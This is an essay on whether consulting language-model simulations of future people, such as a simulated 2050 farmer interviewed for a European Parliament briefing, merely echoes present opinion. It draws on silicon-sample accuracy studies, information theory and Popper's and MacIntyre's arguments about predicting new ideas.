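# Consulting simulated future people built from present-day training data: is it circular?

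## Simulated future people and the charge of circularity

A simulated future person is a language model that answers questions as someone living later than any text it was trained on. Planners and researchers use these simulations to ask how people decades from now might judge today's choices. Researchers at the European Parliament, for example, interviewed a simulated farmer from 2050. The charge of circularity is that a model learns from past and present writing, so its picture of 2050 may be current opinion presented as future opinion. A government that acts on that picture may then keep opinion from changing.

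It is reasonable to want to consult future people. The adults of 2050 include today's children and many people not yet born. They cannot vote, fill in a survey or give evidence to a committee, but decisions about farmland, pensions, power stations and nuclear waste will bind them. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for simulating research subjects with language models, and they list "potential future counterfactuals" among the things researchers might explore this way.

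### How a model comes to answer as someone else

*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) describes how developers train a language model to predict the next words in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet and books. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could follow. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that did follow more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to have learned a good deal about facts, styles and opinions. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings so that it behaves as a helpful assistant.

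A model's training cutoff is the date after which it has seen no text. A user can paste later news into the question, which helps if the model is a few months behind, but nobody can do this with news from 2050.

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person. Anthis and colleagues give the example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". The prompt makes the model more likely to produce words that went with this description in its training text, but teaches it nothing new about such men. Some of that text was written by people who fit the description and some by others writing about them. Anthis and colleagues warn that naming a group may pull an answer towards, for example, a blog post about race. For a farmer in 2050, the training text includes plenty of description in climate projections, policy reports and novels, but all of it was written by present or past writers and none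 by such farmers.

### How well silicon samples match living people

A silicon sample is a set of persona-prompted model answers used in place of a survey. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) credits the term to Argyle and colleagues, whose demographic prompts reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) has since applied the method to policy, using simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Simulating living people is a good first test of the method because researchers can check the answers by asking the people themselves.

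Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer interviewed each adult for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. To simulate each participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a model's prompt, told it to imitate that person, and asked survey questions whose answers were not in the prompt. Their revised results, from November 2026, use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

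| Source of the answers | Share of participants' survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model with interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A persona prompt made of demographic details did hardly better than picking the most popular answer every time, while a two-hour interview with the person helped a lot. The 85% figure often quoted for this work comes from an earlier version and is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. On the revised numbers, the interviews alone would score about 87% by that ratio, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75%, which makes the 87% less impressive. In economic games for real money,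 adding interviews and survey answers gave no improvement over demographics.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test and got a worse result. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their simulated counterparts. Accuracy, measured by how close an answer came on its scale, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 when the model had only demographic details and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between a person and the matching simulation was about 0.20. Part of the difference from Park and colleagues is probably due to the questions, since a two-hour talk about work, family and politics is more relevant to a general attitude survey than to a study of, for example, luxury consumption.

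Simulations do better at predicting how a whole group will react. For the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In each experiment, one group read a message and another did not, and the effect was the difference between their answers. The researchers had GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, answer as members of both groups and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Across 476 effects the correlation was 0.85, and for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data, it was 0.90. The version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports a strong correlation, with accuracy similar to that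 of pooled human forecasts.

However, correlation does not measure the size of effects. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be perfect. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The predictions were often right about which of two messages would work better, but they were a poor guide to whether the difference would matter.

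The same exaggeration shows up between social groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries, against a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic details. No model predicted individuals better than the best such table. The models also greatly overstated how much identity affects people's answers. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to roughly 67% in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. A label like "a farmer in 2050" would probably have a similar effect and produce someone who talks about soil and drought in every answer, though these tests did not include future personas.

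### What changes when the people do not exist yet

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, find limited guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real people, even living ones. Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful. They identify five obstacles and think all are tractable: too little variety in the answers, systematic errors about particular groups, sycophancy (answers that please the user), humanlike output produced by mechanisms unlike human ones, and poor generalization to situations unlike the known data. They recommend using simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than raising a false one. For anything beyond that, they want predictions tested on data the model has not seen.

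Two of those obstacles are more serious for a simulated future person. The first is sycophancy. A persona from 2050 who answers a politician's questions may reflect what the politician hopes to hear, and no real constituent from that year can contradict it. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict, as an outside expert, how people would respond, instead of telling it to be one of them. This approach is easy to apply to 2050 and would at least encourage predictions that include uncertainty.

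Generalization is a harder problem. The unpublished experiments in the GPT-4 study were new to the model, but the participants were contemporaries, or nearly so, of people who had written its training text. Success there is evidence that the model can handle unseen questions, but much weaker evidence that it can handle an unseen period. Anthis and colleagues hold that only rigorous empirical testing can settle what simulations are worth. Such testing is practical for living people, but researchers can't decisively test simulations of the people of 2050 until 2050. Until then, they can only test the method on past periods for which they know what came next.

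Oswald (2025), in *Artificial Utopia*, wants to use simulation to study new democratic institutions. But because language models learn from the text of specific contemporary cultures, he calls it "an unsolved problem" how, if at all, they can represent a shift in values that a citizens' assembly or a cooperative firm might cause. He also asks which properties of a model researchers would measure to detect such a shift, and how those properties would correspond to anything in humans. His examples concern change caused by a single institution, whereas a quarter of a century contains many such changes, some of them in reaction to others.

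### Three claims inside one charge

People who call the consultation of simulated future people circular may mean any of three things.

The echo claim is that the answers repeat opinion already present in the training text or the prompt. If a 2050 persona condemns cheap flights in the words of a 2024 campaign leaflet, its answer is an echo. But if the model has learned that disapproval of flying grew over fifteen years, and answers as though the growth had continued, the answer is an extrapolation, and the echo claim is false of it. One can partly check this by asking the same question without the date. If the answer stays the same, the date had no effect. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model extrapolated, since it may simply have switched to present-day clichés about the future.

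The novelty claim is that the answers cannot contain ideas which do not yet exist. It can be true even where the echo claim is false. Someone writing in 1900 could have correctly extrapolated the movement for women's votes, but would have had nothing to say about who should own a person's genetic data. The novelty claim is also less clear than it looks, because most new ideas use old parts, and a model can combine old parts in ways that nobody has written down. Even so, the model might not combine them as future people will, and people might not be able to recognise the right combination beforehand.

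The freezing claim is that living people keep opinion from moving by acting on the answers. Researchers who study value lock-in, the entrenchment of one period's values so that later change becomes hard, take this possibility seriously. The freezing claim doesn't follow from the echo claim, because a planning office can commission an interview full of echoes and never use it, in which case opinion will move as it would have anyway. Freezing can also happen without echoes. Officials might build laws and schools around an extrapolation of where opinion will be by 2050, and so make it harder for opinion to move past that point.

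The process is strictly circular only if the echo claim and the freezing claim are both true. Present opinion then shapes the model's answer, the answer shapes decisions, and the decisions shape the opinion that the next model learns from. If the novelty claim is also true, the model adds no new ideas to this circle, though people outside it may still have them.

### Three uses that need different evidence

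How much the charge of circularity matters depends on what the simulation is for. If a ministry wants to forecast what people will think in 2050, accuracy is what matters. The natural evidence is a backtest, in which the method receives only data up to some past date and its predictions are compared with what followed. The minimum standard is the persistence forecast, which predicts that opinion will stay at its last measured level. A simulation that only repeats the opinions in its training data cannot beat that forecast, because at best it makes the same prediction.

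Others want somebody to speak for future people's interests, roughly as a guardian speaks for a child without having to predict what the child will believe at forty. People in 2050 will have an interest in drinkable groundwater whatever their opinions are, and a study of the aquifer is better evidence for that than a simulated interview. This use requires evidence about future living conditions and about which interests hold up across many possible sets of values. It also requires a reason to accept this spokesman over another, which may be hard to find because synthetic respondents, as Bickley says, have no lived experience and no real stake in the issue. The echo claim is a serious objection where interests depend on values, as when a valley can either stay as it is or become a reservoir, and the model generates arguments for whichever choice the writers of its training text admired.

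A simulated future person may also prompt living people to think further ahead. The persona could do this even if it were wrong about everything, as a novel can. To test this use, researchers could have some planning groups talk to the persona and others not, then compare whether the first groups' plans look at later costs or consider more possibilities. Backtesting the persona's opinions would not answer that question. The danger is that participants come away believing they have learned what 2050 will be like. Bickley describes the general problem with a phrase from the scholars Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, "illusions of understanding", and a fluent character with a name and a farm seems well suited to cause them.

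### The information limit

For forecasting, at least, we can state exactly what the dependence on present text rules out. Let V be the values that people will hold at the later date, D the training data, P the prompt and A the model's answer. Let I be mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and it is zero when the two things are independent.

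Now suppose that A depends on V only through D and P. In other words, for anyone who already has the data and the prompt, the answer adds no further clue about V; whatever variation remains comes from the random choice among probable words. Then

I(V;A) ≤ I(V;D,P).

The proof splits the information that A, D and P jointly carry about V in two ways. This joint information equals I(V;D,P) plus whatever A adds once D and P are known, which is zero by assumption. It also equals I(V;A) plus whatever D and P add once A is known, which cannot be negative. So I(V;A) is at most I(V;D,P), a result called the data processing inequality. Future values and present text are related because both grow out of present conditions, and the inequality does not require future values to cause present text.

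The ceiling set by the inequality need not be zero. Suppose public support for an issue either rises or falls in each decade, with both equally likely at the outset, and a trend continues into the next decade seven times in ten. A model that infers the last decade's direction from its training text and predicts the same again will be right 70 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. In bits, the uncertainty about the next decade's direction falls from 1 to −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88, so the training data provide about 0.12 bits of information about it. That is a small amount, and no improvement in the model can raise it. But a planner choosing between two designs, one suited to rising support and one to falling, would choose correctly 20 more times in every 100 by using the model than by tossing a coin.

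A real model will usually fall below the ceiling. If it misreads the past trend one time in five, it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 times in 100, and the shared information drops to about 0.04 bits. If it gives the same answer regardless of the trend, the shared information is zero, however confident the answer sounds. Accuracy also falls as the predictions reach further ahead. If each decade's direction depends only on the decade before, with the same odds of seven in ten, even a perfect reading of the last decade correctly predicts the direction of the third decade from now only about 53 times in 100. This is a reason to doubt a confident persona from 2050 even when the same method does well at five years.

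Where opinion moves slowly, today's majority view is a decent guess at the majority view in ten years, so a model that merely repeats it will often be right. Last year's survey would be right just as often, and a decision-maker can use it without consulting a model. A persistence forecast, which assumes that opinion will not change, is therefore a more important comparison for the model than a coin flip.

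All of this assumes that the answer and the future values have no other connection, but acting on the answer creates one. Suppose the data and the prompt hold no information about the future on some question, so the model in effect tosses a coin. A ministry publishes the result, schools teach it, and by 2050 people believe it. The answer and the future values now share one bit of information, while the data and the prompt still share none with either. Anyone who checked the prediction in 2050 would find it correct, and might well mistake the ministry's influence for accurate forecasting by the model.

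## A farmer from 2050 interviewed by European Parliament researchers

In July 2025 the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), which prepares research for members of the European Parliament, published a briefing in which it put a policy question to a simulated farmer living in 2050. The interview is a good test of the echo claim because anyone can read the scenario behind it.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of 2050 in which the European Union has fallen behind in space, and had it invent someone living in that world. The model produced Matteo Lefevre, a 44-year-old on a commune in the Dordogne, a rural part of south-western France. They then asked him what his member of the European Parliament (MEP) should prioritise. His answer combined the scenario's troubles in space with a complaint about the neglect of rural areas.

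### Where the answer came from

The scenario, "Inertia", is one of four in EPRS's *EU capabilities in space* (2025), published three months before the briefing. In it, orbit is crowded with satellites, debris is increasing, and governments struggle to limit launches by private companies. The EU and its companies own only 3% of the satellites. The scenario also includes public opinion. Citizens feel that they do not get a fair share of the benefits of space, and many doubt that the EU can meet their needs.

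So the prompt already contained everything Lefevre had to tell his MEP about debris, weak regulation or unfair benefits. The problem is worse for fairness and distrust, because the prompt included public opinion as well as the facts behind it. Researchers who want to learn what people would think in such a world have to leave public opinion out of the description they give the model.

The Dordogne and the commune come from the persona. The source of the complaint about rural neglect is less clear, since the Inertia text does not mention farmers or the countryside. The closest it comes is a sentence about ageing and urbanisation turning people's attention from space to problems on Earth, from which a model might infer that villages have lost out. The complaint could also come from the persona, because many people expect a Dordogne farmer to feel overlooked, or from the writing of the 2020s.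 French farmers blocked motorways in early 2024, and the press had been covering rural anger in France for years before that.

Those familiar complaints probably came from the persona, but this is an inference from the resemblance between texts. It is a much safer inference that the space themes came from the scenario, because they were in the prompt. A single answer can't show whether the model would have raised rural neglect without the scenario, or with a dentist from Lyon instead of a farmer.

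Interviewing Lefevre in a different scenario would help to settle where his complaint of neglect comes from. EPRS offers three other futures for 2050. In the bleakest, the EU's institutions dissolve by 2040, so he would have no MEP to advise. In another, the EU economy grows by 5 to 6% a year, a fusion reactor has produced cheap power since 2039, and everyone has access to the benefits of space technology. If he still complained of neglect there, the complaint would have to come from the persona or the training text.

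The briefing warns that outputs of this kind may project past trends and reinforce the status quo. In this case a person had already projected the trends when writing Inertia, which assumes growth of 0 to 2% a year, an ageing population, and politics dominated by immigration and defence, all familiar in Europe in 2025. GPT-4 then created a farmer to fit those assumptions. An official who finds the farmer's answer plausible may only be recognising a colleague's assumptions.

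The European Commission's foresight team had similar trouble at a workshop described in EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026). Visitors talked with four AI personas from 2040 and found some of the answers too specific. They also said it is hard to design policy for people whose values nobody knows. The personas' designers had started from present-day worries such as housing costs and insecure platform work, according to EU Policy Lab's *Coming of Age 20/40*.

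Lefevre, who is 44 in 2050, would have been born in 2005 or 2006, so he would have been about 19 when the briefing appeared. Researchers could also have learned about his generation more simply, by going to the Dordogne and asking people of that age what they wanted from their MEP. The answers wouldn't show what they will want at 44, but they would at least show where this generation is starting from.

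### What a model does with a date it has never seen

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* how a future date might affect a model's answer. They hoped to obtain AI safety research that nobody had done yet, for example by asking a model for posts from a specialist forum in 2050, but their argument applies to any text from the future.

They treat a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which developers collect text from the internet and turn it into training data. They treat a prompt as words the camera has already recorded. The model infers what kind of world most probably produced those words and continues the text accordingly.

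If the prompt is dated 2050, the model might treat it as text that developers collected in 2050. It would then have to predict how the world will change by 2050 and what someone would write then. Alternatively, it might treat the prompt as text collected before its training cutoff. It would then simulate what Hubinger and colleagues call a counterfactual present, which is today's world altered just enough to contain the words in the prompt. Often the smallest alteration is that someone today is writing fiction about 2050.

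A little probability shows why a model might lean towards fiction. Let R mean that the author of a text really lives in 2050, and let F mean that the author lives earlier and is imagining 2050. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change belief, gives

P(R | text) / P(F | text) = [P(R) / P(F)] × [P(text | R) / P(text | F)].

The training data contain many examples of F and none of R, so P(R) / P(F) is small. The last ratio could make up for this if the prompt had features found only in real writing from 2050, but the model learned what such writing looks like from people imagining it. Suppose, for illustration, that P(F) is a thousand times P(R) and the prompt fits both equally well. The model will then write as a present-day author imagining 2050 about 999 times in 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues do not think R is hopeless, because training data come from many dates and a model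 could reasonably predict that later text will be added.

This determines whether Lefevre is a man who has lived through another 25 years of history or a man of the 2020s placed in a strange world. A man of the 2020s can learn from the scenario that debris fills the sky, but not what people came to think about Europe, land or fairness while it was building up. His answer could still interest someone who wants to know how people with today's values would react to those conditions. But it would be misleading as a forecast of values, because only the circumstances have changed.

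In January 2023 Hubinger and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that models behave like this, all of it from versions of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that came before GPT-4. Even when they told the model to write from a future date, it tended to use "today" to mean its own present. They also showed one version excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date.

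However, the effect was erratic. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections in years that had no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers concluded only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. These tests led them to remove a future date from one of their own example prompts, because it was not clear that the date had a real effect.

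They were more confident that developers could train a model to predict the future properly. Developers could present training text in date order, so that the model always predicts text newer than any it has seen. But the model would be trained mostly on very short gaps and might not predict well across 25 years. Developers could also label every training text with its date and web address, so that a user could request a text labelled 2050. This would work only if the model treated the label as genuine.

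### Evidence from newer models

Some models released since then have still treated the real future as fiction. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3, which had training data only through 2024, before it had internet access. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it rejected the date and accused him of trickery. For *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) read the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro displays before it answers. When the model was given real news from 2026, its reasoning mentioned satire and alternate reality, and once included a guess that the user wanted a forecast presented as current news. Its answers were nearly always reasonable anyway. These are anecdotes about a single model, but they fit the guess about GPT-3.5 well, because the news came from after the training cutoff and the model treated it as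 invented.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year a language model treats as the present. They gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether it favoured a past-tense verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). They took the model's present to be the first year for which it no longer favoured the past tense. They then told the model that it was a different year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250.

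A small model trained on instructions of this kind stated the assigned year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told it was 2041, it reported 2041 but still used verb tenses as if it were 2024. The best of the other models, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year and got the tense right for 53.3% of years. These results concern verb tense rather than values, and all these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, a persona's statement that it is 2050 shows only that the model can repeat the date.

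Researchers have also directly tested how well models reproduce people's values, though only for past years, where real surveys provide the correct answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The prompts named neither country nor year, only the country, or both, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times. They then placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of values, where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

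Naming the country moved the models' answers by 0.39 to 0.55 units and made them much more accurate. Adding the year of the latest survey improved accuracy by at most 0.009 units. This is partly expected, because a model asked about Japan with no date should already describe recent Japan. But the undated answers were closest to surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and adding the year did not bring them up to date.

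When Daryani and colleagues compared a model's answers for different years, the changes were usually in roughly the right direction but too small. In the ten countries with the clearest trends, the typical change in a model's answers was 45 to 68% of the real one, depending on the model. Where a country had reversed course, the models reproduced the turn in only 4 of 24 cases. The answers look like a cautious extrapolation of the general drift towards secular and individualist values. That is better than a pure echo, which would show no change, but the answers reflect little of when particular countries moved or turned back.

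Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, got a similar result on a larger scale. They assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question and country in two different years. They had six models predict both results from prompts that differed only in the year. For each model, they left out the quarter of questions on which it had shown the least knowledge. Even so, in 80 to 87% of the pairs where opinion had noticeably changed, both predictions were closer to the same one of the two results. Compared with giving no date, naming the year improved 20 to 44% of the predictions and made a similar share worse, but it helped with older years when opinion had since changed a great deal.

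One of their examples comes from France, where 46.5% of people agreed in 2010 that there was too much worry about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs, but only 17.4% agreed in 2020. A persona with the values of 2010 would have been badly wrong about that question ten years later, and Lefevre lives 25 years after his briefing. When opinion had shifted strongly, the models predicted the right direction 82 to 94% of the time for questions about family and priorities in life, but only about half the time for questions about democracy and social inequality. The question of what an MEP should do is closer to the political ones.

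The models' training data included text from past years but includes none from 2050, so the values people will hold then should be even harder to predict. A future date might still change a model's answers more than a past date does, because so much writing about the future has a recognisable style, but the change in style wouldn't make the answers better informed about 2050. In *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, Lantta (2025) collected 108 descriptions of 2050 from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, in which the word "religion" occurs only three times. The descriptions lean towards a secular Western outlook, which Lantta thinks is most likely due to the training data.

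Users can try to get around this by asking more firmly. *Time-R1* (2025) prompts its model for news written from the perspective of a future date, "not as a prediction from the present", but also tells it to analyse current trends and avoid extreme or highly unlikely scenarios. Those instructions are sensible if the aim is plausible headlines, but they also encourage the model to project past trends, which the European Parliament's researchers warned about.

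### A control that anyone can run

None of these tests shows what influenced Lefevre's answer in particular, but anyone with access to a model can find out what influences the answers of a simulated farmer like him. They can ask the same question many times of a farmer in 2025, the same farmer in 2050 without the scenario, and the same farmer in 2050 with the scenario. Below are invented results for 100 runs of each version.

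| Version of the farmer | Answers that mention space debris | Answers that mention rural neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, no scenario | 0 | 70 |
| 2050, no scenario | 2 | 74 |
| 2050, with scenario | 90 | 72 |

Here the debris comes from the scenario, because it appears only when the scenario is included. Changing the date or the scenario makes little difference to rural neglect, so that comes from the persona, the question or the model's general tendencies. The rise from 70 to 74 is well within the margin of error, which is about 12 percentage points with 100 runs of each version and would be about 6 with 400.

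GPT-4 invented the Lefevre persona after reading the scenario, so his description may carry traces of the scenario into the versions meant to omit it. Writing one description by hand and using it unchanged throughout is safer. Even then, a 44-year-old in 2025 was born around 1981 and a 44-year-old in 2050 around 2006, so a difference between them may reflect the model's picture of two generations as well as two dates.

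Each run should start a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them. Whoever sorts the answers by topic should not know which version each answer came from. Varying the wording also helps, in case the result depends on one phrase. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) gave each simulated respondent a randomly chosen version of the instructions and listed the persona's details in random order.

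Running the model a hundred times is not equivalent to interviewing a hundred farmers, however. Daryani and colleagues point out that the variation in a model's repeated answers need not match the variation among people. They asked their models for percentages instead. The same method can work here, with the model estimating what share of farmers would choose each item on a list of priorities.

If the 2025 farmer and the 2050 farmer without a scenario give different answers, researchers can try more dates, such as 2035, 2070 and 2100, to help tell whether the model is extending a trend or switching to clichés about the future. If it is extending a trend, the difference from the 2025 answers should usually grow as the dates get later. Clichés are likely to appear as soon as the date is clearly in the future and then change little. This pattern is only a clue, since real trends also level off.

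A fourth version would test the counterfactual present more directly by giving the 2025 farmer the scenario, rewritten as a description of the world today. If his answers match those of the 2050 farmer with the scenario, the model is probably treating 2050 as the present with different facts. The interview might still prompt discussion at a planning meeting, but as a forecast of what people will value in 2050, it would add nothing to a survey of farmers today.

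## Whether ideas not yet held can be predicted, and what such predictions would justify

Even if Lefevre, the simulated farmer, passed all those checks, he might still lack ideas that people will first have in 2040. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict such ideas, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. His argument is the best support for the novelty claim, though it covers fewer changes in values than one might expect. Even an accurate prediction of what people will value does not settle why anyone should act on it now.

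### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history has laws or trends from which one can foretell its course. Marx was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from Popper's preface in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
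2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who warned at the end of the eighteenth century that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day, but he could not know what people would later learn about farming and population control.

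The second step is the crucial one. Popper's basic reason for it is that people who knew today what they will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof, so he worked out a formal one elsewhere. Its conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a predictor that calculated its own next result would already have that result when it finished, so the prediction would come too late. Popper extended this to whole societies, and a language model that people consult is part of the society whose future knowledge it would have to predict.

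*Popper and the Course of History*, an essay in the free-market economics magazine Mises Wire, replies that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this does not show that there will be any. Likewise, a teacher who tells a class that they cannot know the answers they do not know has not shown that the exam contains such questions. In the version quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote that we cannot "anticipate today" what we shall know only tomorrow. This is a stronger claim than that we cannot know it today, and it is sometimes false. As the Mises Wire essay notes, people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

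This reply defeats Popper's claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone. But it makes little practical difference to predictions about 2050, because nobody anticipated many past discoveries, and the essay itself says such surprises will probably keep shaping history.

Popper accepted some social prediction, allowing that economists can say what will happen under stated conditions. He rejected unconditional long-range prophecy, which works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is close to being such a system, but no society is. McDonough suggests, as a rough guide, that one might predict the effect of a precisely described economic stimulus over the next few years, but not over 50 or 100.

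Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, so it cannot support an unconditional prediction. This is a problem for any model that extrapolates opinion from its training text. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested usually missed changes in the direction of a country's trend. Sometimes a prediction changes the conditions it depends on. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and repair it.

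### MacIntyre and the invention of the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre sharpened the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, so there is no future invention left to predict. MacIntyre applies this to any radically new concept, in science or elsewhere. Nobody could have predicted Athenian tragedy, or Luther's doctrine that faith alone justifies, before somebody had worked out the idea.

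The word "radically" is meant to exclude cases like television. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane, but anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them. MacIntyre calls this an additive construction from existing concepts. He adds that Verne only foretold flying machines and did not predict them on rational grounds.

MacIntyre still allows that historians can explain an innovation afterwards and that researchers can study how often innovations occur in a given period. He also allows predictions that leave out the important detail. He imagines a chess player who always makes the same moves as his identical twin. If the player hears that his twin faced the same position yesterday, he can predict that he will make his twin's move, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop. Similarly, one can safely predict that people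 in 2050 will condemn something that hardly anyone questions now, but a ministry cannot act on that prediction until somebody identifies what they will condemn.

MacIntyre's other argument, about computers, is weaker. The logician Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a rich enough branch of mathematics, whether a proof of it exists. MacIntyre concludes that no program could identify even some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This does not follow, because Church's result only rules out a procedure that gets every formula right, and a program could still get some of them right. The case against predicting new ideas therefore has to rest on the example of the wheel.

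MacIntyre had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that human affairs lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation needs. The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of this, but in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972) he treated unpredictability as a symptom of how people's interpretations of themselves help make events what they are.

Taylor's point applies well to values. American campaigners began using the phrase "sexual harassment" in the mid-1970s. Women had long experienced the behaviour, but the phrase let them recognise many separate incidents as one kind of wrong, complain about it and sue over it. No survey in 1960 could have measured opinion on sexual harassment, because the respondents did not have the category.

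The example also shows that MacIntyre's distinction between radically new and additive concepts is blurred, because the phrase combines two old words. In hindsight, nearly every concept looks additive. Even the wheel can be described as a slice of log with a stick through it. MacIntyre offers no test for telling the two kinds of concept apart beforehand.

### What the argument rules out for values

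The wheel argument rules out a well-founded prediction, made today, that spells out a moral view whose concepts nobody has yet formed. It does not prevent a person or a model from forming those concepts today. If Lefevre stated a moral idea that nobody had ever had, the model would have invented it in the 2020s. Whether anyone will hold that idea in 2050 would be a separate question, and Lefevre's statement would be no evidence that they will.

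The argument doesn't count against combining old ideas, but people may be able to combine ideas long before they have reason to expect the combination to matter. Swedes began talking about *flygskam*, or flight shame, in the late 2010s. By 1900, Verne had written about flying machines, and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had estimated how much carbon dioxide from burning coal might warm the Earth. A very imaginative reader of both could have described people who feel guilty about flying, but would have had no reason to choose this over many other combinations, such as guilt about disturbing birds.

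Some values depend on experience as well as concepts. In 1900, people could easily have imagined everyone carrying a telephone, but it would have been much harder to imagine how people would feel about a manager who could reach them at midnight. A legal "right to disconnect", which French workers gained in 2017, makes little sense without that feeling. A model can learn about this experience from people who have written about it. For experiences that begin in the 2030s, its training data contains only guesses by people who have not had them. Missing concepts can also make a model misunderstand plain words, as when a model whose training text stops in 1930 misreads them in later writing.

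New ideas can also upset predictions about old questions. Popper concluded that unforeseen knowledge might defeat any forecast. Suppose a forecast about an existing issue is right 80% of the time if no important new idea intervenes and 50% of the time if one does, and that the chance of such an idea is 20% in each decade. The chance that none arrives in three decades is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the forecast is right with probability 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 65%, which is still better than a coin toss. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of a disruptive idea, but the example shows why Popper's argument weakens long-range forecasts without making them worthless.

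### Ideas that a minority has already written down

Many of the moral changes that people most want to predict happened when a view that a few people already held became common, and so needed no new concept. Aristotle defended slavery in the fourth century BC, more than two thousand years before abolition, but he reported that some people thought it contrary to nature. A model trained only on ancient Greek texts could therefore have learned that slavery was open to moral objection.

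The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah used this pattern in a 2010 *Washington Post* article, which the development writer Duncan Green discusses in *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010). Appiah suggests three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. People have already heard the arguments against it, as they had with slavery for centuries. Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of answering those arguments, for example by asking how anyone could grow cotton without slaves. And its supporters avoid facts that would trouble them, as people did when they wore the cotton without thinking about who had picked it.

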